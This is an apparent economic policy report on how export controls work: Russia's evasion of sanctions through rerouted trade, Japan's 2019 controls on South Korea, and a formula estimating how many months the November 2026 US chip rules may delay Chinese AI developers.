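The controls on Russia are a closer parallel, since they cover chips, machine tools and other technology, and Russia has spent almost five years evading them. *On the Design of Effective Sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, February 2023) ranks about 5,000 products by how much it would hurt Russia if its suppliers stopped selling them. The ranking is based on how much of each product Russia imports, how large a share the sanctioning countries supply, and how hard it is to switch to other suppliers.

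The second property has a more than proportional effect. Suppose a coalition supplies 45% of a product and bans its sale to Russia. With an invented elasticity of 3 between suppliers, the formula for losing a supplier gives a 35% rise in the average price there. If more countries join and the ban covers 90% of supply, the price rises by 216%. Doubling the coverage makes the rise about six times as large because the last few sellers are the hardest to replace.

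The actual sanctions had little relation to this ranking. By October 2022, the EU or the United States had restricted about 44% of product categories, but both had restricted fewer than half of these. Among products that Russia imported in similar amounts, the restricted ones did not rank systematically higher than the rest. Hausmann and colleagues then simulated several policies in a trade model with input-output links between industries.

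| Policy | Russia's loss of welfare |
|---|---|
| EU and US bans as of October 2022 | 0.5% |
| All allies adopt the US list | 0.8% |
| All allies adopt the EU list | 0.9% |
| All allies ban the highest-ranked products, same export value as the EU list | 1.2% |
| The same ranking, with 50% more exports banned | 1.7% |

Some of the increase in Russia's loss from 0.5% to 0.9% comes from banning more goods. To separate that from the effect of coordination, Hausmann and colleagues simulated a less coordinated ban on the same value of exports as the EU list, and Russia's loss was 0.7%. Moving from that ban to the best joint list raises the loss by about 60%. In the published version, Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2024), *On the design of effective sanctions*, the increase is about 80%.

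The coalition loses only about 0.01% in every case. Russia was a minor customer, and *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) found that the banned products made up 0.8% of French exports. China buys a third of what ASML sells, so allies have far more to lose from joining chip controls.

The model has two large errors that bias its estimate of the loss in opposite directions. It assumes full enforcement, so no banned product reaches Russia through another country, which overstates the loss. Some of its elasticities come from small changes in trade, which probably makes Russia look more adaptable than it would be in a large shock.

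### What reached Russia

In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) measured evasion directly through the end of 2023 using Russian customs records, which list both where a shipment came from and where the product was made. They collected the bans of 35 countries by hand, down to ten-digit product codes. They compared banned flows, such as a German machine that Germany had stopped selling to Russia, with the same product from countries that had not banned it and with other German products.

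Russia's imports of banned products from the countries that had banned their sale were 32% lower in the second quarter of 2022 and 72% lower by the end of 2023, or 55% lower on average. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, more than doubled. Almost all of that increase came from rerouting. About two thirds of the extra goods were made in countries that had banned their sale to Russia, and few were made in the friendly countries themselves.

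The new routes made up for about half of the loss. Imports of sanctioned products from all sources fell by 27% relative to other products. Monthly totals followed the same pattern, dropping from a pre-war peak of $24 billion to $14 billion in March 2022 and recovering to about $18 billion in 2023. Russian customs may have missed some shipments, particularly from neighbours in Russia's customs union, but other countries' export records show an even larger fall.

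*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), explains how one of the routes worked. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union with Russia, and European goods bound for them can cross Russian territory. After March 2022, EU and British exports to the three countries jumped, by an extra 20% to 45% for sanctioned goods. About half of the unusual exports never appeared in the three countries' import records, which suggests that the goods stayed in Russia.

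New routes of this kind appeared within two to four months, but the extra trade through the three countries, including goods that went missing on the way, came to only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. Other countries carried much more. Less of the trade in dual-use goods went missing after the EU restricted their transit through Russia in February 2023. Goods whose sellers usually depend on bank finance took these routes less often, presumably because banks feared penalties.

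The effect of pressure on intermediaries was even clearer in India. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) of KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, follow the 50 types of product that Western governments consider most important to Russian weapons, known as common high priority (CHP) goods. They report that Indian exports to Russia of one category, which includes electronic components and cameras, rose from at most $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about such business.

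### Conflicting counts of military goods

Estimates of Russia's access to military parts differ widely. Risinger and colleagues find that the value of its imports of high priority goods fell by more than half for an extended period. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that countries outside the sanctions coalition fully replaced the lost supplies for a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of strategic ones. In a separate French-language paper, Emlinger and Lefebvre put Russia's imports of dual-use goods at $52.9 billion in 2023, up 40% from 2021. The KSE Institute had earlier estimated, according to the news site UBN, that imports of military components fell only 9.1% in the first nine months of 2023.

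Part of the disagreement arises because the dual-use total includes many machines, chemicals and metals that are not on the list of 50. KSE Institute's newer figures rely on the exports to Russia that other countries report, and Risinger and colleagues accept that this method undercounts evasion. Prices account for some of the rest, because a total in dollars can rise while the number of parts falls.

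Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). If the prices of all Russia's dual-use imports had risen that much, spending 40% more would have bought about 25% fewer goods. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, which means that their price doubled.

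Not every source finds such large mark-ups. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) calculate in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that by 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for high priority goods. But for most of the war, Russia paid its suppliers overall less than 50% above world prices. They warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat outliers and mixed units. Egorov and colleagues found no unusual rise in the price per kilogram of sanctioned products, but Russian buyers may have switched to cheaper, worse versions, which would hide a mark-up in the average price.

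Chips were the hardest of the high-priority goods to replace. Russia had bought most of its supply from the Netherlands, and it seems to have stocked up, since those purchases rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million in December. After the ban, Hong Kong became the main source, but it did not make up for the lost Dutch sales, and much of what it sold was probably resold Western chips. Machine tools are the only group of high-priority goods that Russia imports more of than before the war. It buys them mostly from China, at about four times the price other customers pay.

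Russia's machine tool imports resemble chips that a rival supplier will sell to China's AI industry at a high price, and Russia's chip imports resemble HBM. Russia could turn to China for machine tools, but China has no comparable outside supplier of HBM or lithography machines.

### From lost imports to lost output

Egorov and colleagues matched customs records with the accounts of more than 2 million firms, because trade figures alone cannot show whether the controls damaged Russian production. Revenue at firms that had imported soon-to-be-banned products before the war fell by about 14% relative to other firms in the same industry. The fall was about 20% in science and technology. The fall was no smaller in 2023 than in 2022, which suggests that stockpiles did not delay the damage much and that firms had not recovered after two years of adaptation.

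Suppliers and customers of the affected firms also lost sales. Moll and colleagues saw no such cascades in Germany, but they compared whole industries, where gains at one firm can offset losses at another, while the Russian study compared individual firms. Egorov and colleagues checked for such gains in Russia and still found losses at the level of narrow industries.

| Outcome | What the trade model assumed or predicted | What researchers observed |
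|---|---|---|
| Trade in banned goods | Bans fully enforced | Direct imports down 55%, total imports of the products down 27% |
| Economic damage | Welfare down 0.5–0.9% | Exposed firms' revenue down 14% |
| Military capability | Not modelled | Firms with military contracts also lost revenue, but weapons makers still use Western equipment |

No one has isolated what the export bans did to Russia's whole economy. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) describes the economy as stagnating, but sanctions on oil and banks, the war and the labour shortage all contribute to that. A loss of 0.5% would be too small to separate from these effects, so the forecast by Hausmann and colleagues remains untested. In *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, Funke and Wende (2025) have since built a structural model of the Russian controls that includes loopholes and workarounds.

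Ukrainian investigators regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. KSE Institute (2026) has also identified older Western equipment in Russian arms factories, including Swedish compressors at an aircraft plant that makes missiles and Swedish measuring machines used to make missile engines. Like SMIC's lithography tools, those machines keep working after sales stop. A government at war can also give its missile plants priority for scarce parts, so a large fall in total imports may reduce weapons production only slightly.

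### Japan and South Korea in 2019

In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to clean and etch wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible screens. Japan cited security concerns, while South Korea considered the move retaliation for court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

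The Korea Economic Research Institute, a business-funded think tank, estimated that month that a 30% shortage of chip materials would cut South Korean GDP by 2.2%. No such shortage occurred. Japan began approving photoresist shipments in August, Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, and the South Korean economy grew by about 2% that year. The forecast may have been right about the effect of a 30% shortage, but it was wrong about the size of the shortage, which the modeller has to assume.

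Companies replaced the materials at very different speeds. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to less than $10 million in 2020. The Korean company Soulbrain increased its output of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials started mass production of the gas in mid-2020. Manufacturers therefore needed about a year to replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride, with an existing Korean chemical industry to build on.

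Photoresist for the most advanced lithography was harder to replace. Samsung bought some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and the American company DuPont agreed to build production in South Korea, but three years later Japan still supplied most of South Korea's photoresist imports. Some of the replacement supply came from the restricting country's own companies working abroad. The American foreign direct product rule exists largely to prevent this kind of substitution.

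Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed to compensate the former labourers from a Korean fund. It is doubtful that the controls helped bring about that proposal, since the change of government explains it at least as well. The controls did encourage South Korea to subsidise its own suppliers. But the case is weak evidence about the effects of an embargo, because Japan licensed most of what its customers wanted.

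### The general record on sanctions

Large collections of sanctions cases mostly record whether the target gave in. The best known, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 204 episodes up to 2000 and classifies about a third as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, mainly because he attributed the rest to military force or other causes.

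The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers 729 cases from 1950 to 2016. It records the type of each sanction, its objective and how far it succeeded. Sanctions succeeded increasingly often until about 1995 and less often afterwards. Trade fell most when countries banned all trade with each other. Partial bans, the category closest to the chip controls, had weaker and more varied effects.

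Sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 show why economic harm should be measured separately from political results. Sanctioned Russian firms lost revenue, assets and staff compared with similar firms, but the sanctions neither led Russia to return Crimea nor prevented its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, as the Mercatus Center's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Instrument* points out. The policy would therefore look effective in a study of company accounts but not in a study of Russian decisions.

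The one-third success rate is a poor starting estimate for the chip controls. Governments usually impose sanctions to extract a concession, and most of the statistics leave out cases that ended with a threat. BIS wants to deny China technology, which it can do even if Beijing concedes nothing. There is little research on this narrower aim. Egorov and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Cathrin Mohr and Christoph Trebesch call the effects of export controls on their targets heavily understudied.

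### Substitution, leakage and allies in numbers

The time it takes to replace an input depends mostly on whether someone outside the coalition already makes it. Germany replaced four fifths of its lost gas within nine months by buying from existing producers. New smuggling and transit routes into Russia took two to four months to open. South Korea needed about a year to make most of its own hydrogen fluoride, and it still depended on Japanese photoresist after more than three years. CXMT is still not making HBM in volume two years after the American ban.

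A modeller could therefore set the elasticity near zero for the first quarter, apart from buyers' existing stocks, and raise it quickly only for goods that neutral countries already sell. For other goods, two years is too short for a large rise. The Russian case is a reason for caution even with the easier goods, since exposed firms' revenue had not recovered by the end of 2023.

Leakage into Russia looks similar to the estimates for chips smuggled into China, where price premiums on accelerators implied a leak share of 25% to 67%. New routes and suppliers offset about half of Russia's lost imports, and about two thirds of these extra goods originally came from sanctioning countries. Roughly a third of the lost imports therefore came back by a longer route, in addition to direct shipments that never stopped. The estimate depends heavily on which routes an analyst includes, since the three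 neighbours that attracted most suspicion carried only about a tenth of the lost trade. Counting chips only in the best-known transit countries could similarly underestimate leakage.

Two models predict similar increases in the target's loss when allies join the controls. In Hausmann and colleagues' model, Russia's loss rises from 0.5% to 0.9% when every ally adopts the EU's list. In Funke and Wende's earlier model of chip controls, China's loss rises from just over 0.6% to almost 1.1% when other exporters join the United States. The agreement is only mild support, because in both models the last supplier to leave does the most harm. The Indian episode is more direct evidence. A warning to banks in one country cut a monthly flow of $137 million by 95% within weeks, which suggests that pressure on intermediaries can matter as much as adding another country to the controls.

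## From lost compute to delayed AI capability

Neither the sanctions studies nor the trade models estimate how much a loss of inputs holds back what the target can do. For AI, this requires converting missing accelerators into months of delay. The usual conversion is simple arithmetic, but it works only if compute largely determines how good a developer's models are, and the evidence for that is mixed.

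### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same model quality with half the operations, efficiency doubles, and the developer gains as much as if it had doubled its chips.

Effective compute is total compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth factors multiply too. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. IFP expected China's total compute to grow about 1.9 times between 2026 and the end of 2027. Together, these figures imply that Chinese effective compute would grow about elevenfold a year.

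Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has since published evidence that algorithms matter even more than this suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed how its models have improved since 2023. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations on Grok 3, released in February 2025.

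An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s for three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. That is about 1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies had in total. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that the largest Claude models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, since Anthropic's statement covered only "most" Claude models. Even a final training run several times that size would use a small part of China's compute.

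CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* had reached a similar view from the hardware side. It argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough accelerators for one developer to match the American leaders, and judged that China could already build clusters of 100,000 of them. If both arguments are right, any slowdown from the controls must come mainly from limiting the compute Chinese developers have for work other than the final training run.

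### Training, experiments and customers

A developer divides its compute among training new models, running experiments, and serving users. Few companies publish the split. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that they do so and give a hypothetical disclosure: 64% for research and development of more capable models, 19% for customers, 4% for safety filters, 4% for other research, and 7% idle. Anthropic has begun to report its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

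A developer with the split in the example could lose a third of its compute without cutting research, but only by giving up nearly all its customers. If it cut every use equally, research compute would fall from 64% to 43% of the old total. Most companies would presumably choose something in between, because customers provide revenue and feedback. A national compute figure therefore does not determine how much research is lost.

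Algorithmic progress depends on research compute because most ideas for training models more efficiently fail, and finding the ones that work means training many small and medium-sized models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that he still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since a great deal of it goes into experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

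A simple model puts a number on this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a control cuts research compute by a third and the number of researchers stays the same, progress slows to (2/3)^0.45, or 83% of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency falls to about 4.5-fold. The exponents are one analyst's judgement, and nobody has estimated them for a Chinese company.

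The loss is probably larger when AI systems do part of the research, because they run on accelerators too. If half of the labour in the formula scaled with compute, the exponent on compute would rise from 0.45 to about 0.73, and the same cut would slow progress to 75%. AI already does a substantial share of the work at some companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below 50% after counting growth in research compute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement.

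Some methods also work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A Chinese developer with smaller runs would then gain less from a published method than an American one, so a chip shortage would lower both factors in effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

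### The delay formula

Suppose that without controls a developer's effective compute would grow by a factor of g each year, and that a control leaves it with 1/k of what it would have had at every date. The developer reaches any given level later, when growth has made up for the missing factor. After d years growth multiplies effective compute by g^d, so the delay is the d at which g^d equals k. In months,

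delay = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

For example, losing a third of compute means k = 1.5. The table gives the delay in months for several losses and growth rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Lose 20% (k = 1.25) | Lose a third (k = 1.5) | Lose half (k = 2) | Lose 70% (k = 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
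| 25 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

Each row reflects a different view of how AI improves. A g of 6 fits a developer whose algorithms improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated while its training runs stay the same size. A g of 10 is close to the elevenfold figure for China. A g of 25 combines sixfold algorithmic gains with the long-run 4.2-fold annual growth of frontier training runs. A g of 4 would need much slower algorithmic progress than Ho and colleagues found.

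Because the delay depends on the logarithm of k, large losses of compute are less damaging than they sound. At g = 10, losing half of all compute causes a delay of 3.6 months, the time a developer growing that fast needs to make up a factor of two. The logarithm also makes an error in k matter less than it does in the component accounts. If the true k is 3 instead of 2, the estimated delay rises to 5.7 months, an increase of nearly 60%.

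Faster progress makes the delay shorter in months but not in capability. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the growth rate of effective compute doubled, in the sense that g rose from 10 to 100, halving compute would delay a developer by 1.8 months instead of 3.6. Its models would still be just as far behind in capability, because each month would bring twice as much progress. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up should report the gap in both months and capability.

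### How the assumptions fail

The derivation treats capability as a function of effective compute alone. Comparisons between companies make that hard to believe if compute includes only the operations in the training run. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of ability. Grok 3 scored 138.7 a month later, but its training used about 88 times as many operations. At g = 10, an 88-fold shortfall would have put DeepSeek 23 months behind. Either DeepSeek's algorithms were far more efficient, or it drew on compute that the training count leaves out, such as compute used for experiments or to generate the outputs of other companies' models.

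The link is also loose within a single company. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but on Anthropic's own version of the ECI it scored 137 against 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, as Radar Digital notes, without an equal acceleration in capability. Estimating g from loss would give a much higher number, and a shorter delay, than estimating it from test scores.

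The formula also assumes that k is constant, which is unrealistic. Stockpiles keep k close to 1 in the first months after a rule, but it then rises, and Chinese chip production may later lower it. While k is growing, a developer falls further behind every quarter, so the formula gives the lag only for the date on which the analyst measured k.

The formula also holds g fixed, although a shortage of research compute probably slows algorithmic progress, as Greenblatt's formula implies. That turns a one-time loss into a growing one. If r is the factor by which research compute falls short, and algorithms supply three quarters of the growth in effective compute, each year of shortage adds

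12 × 0.75 × (1 − r^(−0.45)) months

to the lag. For r = 1.5 that is about 1.5 months a year. At g = 11, the initial lag of 2.0 months becomes 3.5 after one year and 5.0 after two.

Larsen and Dean provide a rough check on these numbers. They estimate that capping research on more capable models at 15% of American developers' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems improving AI, by a year. Their example starts from a 64% share, so r is 4.3. At g = 10, the formula gives an immediate delay of 7.6 months, and slower algorithmic progress adds 4.3 months in the first year, for a total of about 12. The agreement may be luck, because the 64% is only an illustration and Larsen and Dean are estimating the date of one event.

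Slower in-house progress on algorithms matters less if a developer can use other people's. Chinese companies read American papers, hire staff with foreign experience and study each other's openly published models. A developer that borrowed all its algorithms would face only the first effect, while one that had to invent them all would face the full 1.5 months a year.

Finally, k may differ between a country and its leading developer. Beijing or the large companies could concentrate scarce accelerators on one project, as CSIS expected, and the best Chinese model might come out on time while smaller developers went without. But if the leading developer is a start-up that rents nearly all its compute abroad, it loses a much larger share of it to the November 2026 rule than China does on average.

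### From the November rule to a delay

The earlier estimates give a range for how much the controls that BIS tightened in November 2026 will delay leading Chinese developers by the end of 2027, compared with the course they were on in October 2026. Estimating this delay requires four inputs.

- The national loss of compute: 20% if the rule only stops rentals from growing, 32% if it ends them, and about 50% under Rhodium Group's stricter package.
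- The part of the shortfall that reaches research, written as a power p, so that r = k^p. With p = 1, developers cut every use equally. With p = 0.5, they protect research at the expense of customers. Nobody has measured p.
- The growth rate g, from 4 to 25.
- The share b of algorithmic progress that a developer has to make for itself, from 0 to 1. This too is a guess.

One year after the cut,

delay = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g) + 9 × b × (1 − r^(−0.45))

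With the middle values below, the delay is 2.1 months. The last column varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National compute lost | 20% | 32% | 50% | 1.2–3.6 |
| Part of the shortfall reaching research (p) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | 25 | 10 | 4 | 1.6–3.1 |
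| Own share of algorithmic progress (b) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5–2.6 |

The estimated delay is about 0.4 months if all four inputs take their most favourable values for China, and about 8.4 months if all four take their least favourable. Those extremes are unlikely because all four inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. A delay of one to four months is a more reasonable reading of the evidence.

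The estimated delay depends most on how much compute is lost. Estimates of that loss vary with whether the rule ends existing contracts, whether smugglers replace some of the rented chips, and whether the United States also closes the other routes. Better estimates of algorithmic progress would also narrow the range of estimated delays, but by less. The trade models leave out smuggling and rental, which is a problem because the loss depends on both.

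The estimate covers only the recent tightening. Nobody has a good figure for how much compute Chinese developers would have had without any of the controls imposed since October 2022. If they would have had two to four times as much, the simple formula gives a delay of 3.6 to 7.2 months at g = 10. That range depends on an assumed k, which would be smaller if Chinese buyers would have stayed with Huawei even without the controls.

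### The measured lag

The capability lag is the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's. An analyst takes a Chinese model's score on an index, finds the date on which an American model first reached it, and counts the months between. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, a level American models had reached in spring 2025.

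The gap in 2026 seems to have been at the shorter end of that range. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had lagged closed models by four months since January 2026, up from three in October 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In December, EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) that the new model from the Beijing company Moonshot had caught up with one American model within 93 days but trailed the best by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

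Other sources give the gap as a percentage.

| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Edwards and Emberson, open against closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| Stanford University's AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

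The Stanford figure comes from a summary by Caixin Global (2026). The Bloomberg figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which adds that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. The last figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, the Chinese state newspaper. Percentages like these are nearly useless for estimating a delay. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another scores 94, the gap is about 3%, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. On a test that the best models have nearly solved, a country could be a year behind and its models could still score almost as high.

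Converting index points into months is safer, although the rate has changed. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, after nearly doubling its speed that spring. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is seven months, but Edwards and Emberson measured four. That rate and the four-month gap can both be right if the frontier has been moving at about 24 points a year in 2026. A rising speed would also fit METR's account of Anthropic.

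Comparing public releases understates the lag, because companies use stronger models internally first. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model Anthropic had in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A Chinese developer that matched Fable 5.2 would still be about 7 points behind Anthropic's best model. It is unknown whether Chinese companies also hold back their best models, but they have less compute and so less reason to.

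### Why the lag is small

If compute alone determined the lag, it should be longer than the four to seven months observed. Rhodium Group projects that under loose policy the United States will have six times as much installed compute as China in 2027, which corresponds to a lag of nine months at g = 10. The shorter observed lag suggests that other factors are helping Chinese developers, and each of them confounds estimates of the controls' effect.

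Greater efficiency can offset some of the lost compute. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach than American ones, which spend heavily on Nvidia chips to maximize performance. Several Chinese models released in 2025, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3, scored close to the American leaders after about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The controls may have caused some of this efficiency by making chips scarce, in which case an estimate that ignores this response overstates the delay. But American developers also became much more efficient, as Anthropic's figures show, so Chinese efficiency would probably have improved without a shortage.

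Distillation may matter as much. A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. For the price of the queries, it benefits from experiments and reinforcement learning that another company paid for. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with those companies and was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it is not a neutral source. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of the same practice, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say it isn't the only explanation for the narrowing gap.

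The delay formula overstates how much a developer's own compute matters when the developer distills another company's model. Such a developer can't get far ahead of the model it copies, so its lag depends on how soon it gains access to that model and how fast it can train. Distillation also lets Chinese developers benefit from some of the American compute that the controls are meant to deny them, because they train on text that American models generate. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, Chinese developers will need more compute of their own to keep up, and the same export controls will cause a longer delay.

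Leaks also shorten the delay. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips supplied about half of Chinese compute, which is one reason the shortfall has been smaller than one would expect from the rules. Methods leak too, through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft, but nobody has estimated how much time this saves.

Stockpiles only delay the effects of export controls. The models that Chinese companies released in 2024 and 2025 ran largely on accelerators bought before rules barred their sale, so a short lag in 2026 is partly a result of policy in 2023 and 2024. The effects of more recent rules should also take time to appear, and other conditions will have changed by then.

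These explanations imply different outcomes in 2027. If leaked chips are the main explanation, the developers that rent the most abroad should fall behind first. If distillation is, every developer that relied on it should slow down once the safeguards improve, whatever its supply of chips. If Chinese algorithms are more efficient, the lag should hardly change. But the safeguards and the rental rule both tightened in the autumn of 2026, and both can affect the same developer, so their effects may be hard to separate.

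### What Chinese developers expect

Company statements are the only direct evidence so far of the November rule's effects. ABC News reported that Tencent told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China". EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said its next-generation model would be late, and that Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Neither company said how many months a model would be delayed. Alibaba's statement is about customers, which would fit a company that protects research by letting its cloud business absorb part of the shortage, as a p below 1 implies.

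The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports more specific expectations from people familiar with two smaller companies. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and thinks the interval could grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

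Moonshot's extra six months is much longer than the two-month middle estimate for the country. At g = 10, a six-month delay means that k is about 3.2, or that the company would lose 68% of its effective compute. That is plausible for a developer that depends on rented chips, and it is also the worst case Moonshot described. If every later release also took twice as long, the company would fall another six months behind with each one, which would mean a lower growth rate rather than a one-time delay.

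Z.AI's case shows how hard it is to attribute a delay to a single cause. One person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had already held up the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model before the rule on rented compute took effect. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says that a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. Within a month, Z.AI was thus losing time to one American measure, expecting to lose more to another, and recovering some of it through efficiency.

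These statements are not fully reliable. Executives have reason to blame a foreign government for a late product, but also to reassure investors that the damage is small. The two accounts of specific delays come from unnamed people, and companies' plans often slip for reasons unrelated to export controls.

Outside forecasts are similar. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of the combined effect of the controls, China's immature chips and the crackdown on distillation. How much of that lag is new depends on the starting point. A nine-month lag would be two months longer than Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months, which at g = 10 corresponds to losing 32% of compute, the same as ending all overseas rental. It would be five months longer than the four-month lag of early 2026, which corresponds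 to losing 62% of compute, more than any of the forecasts for the November rule.
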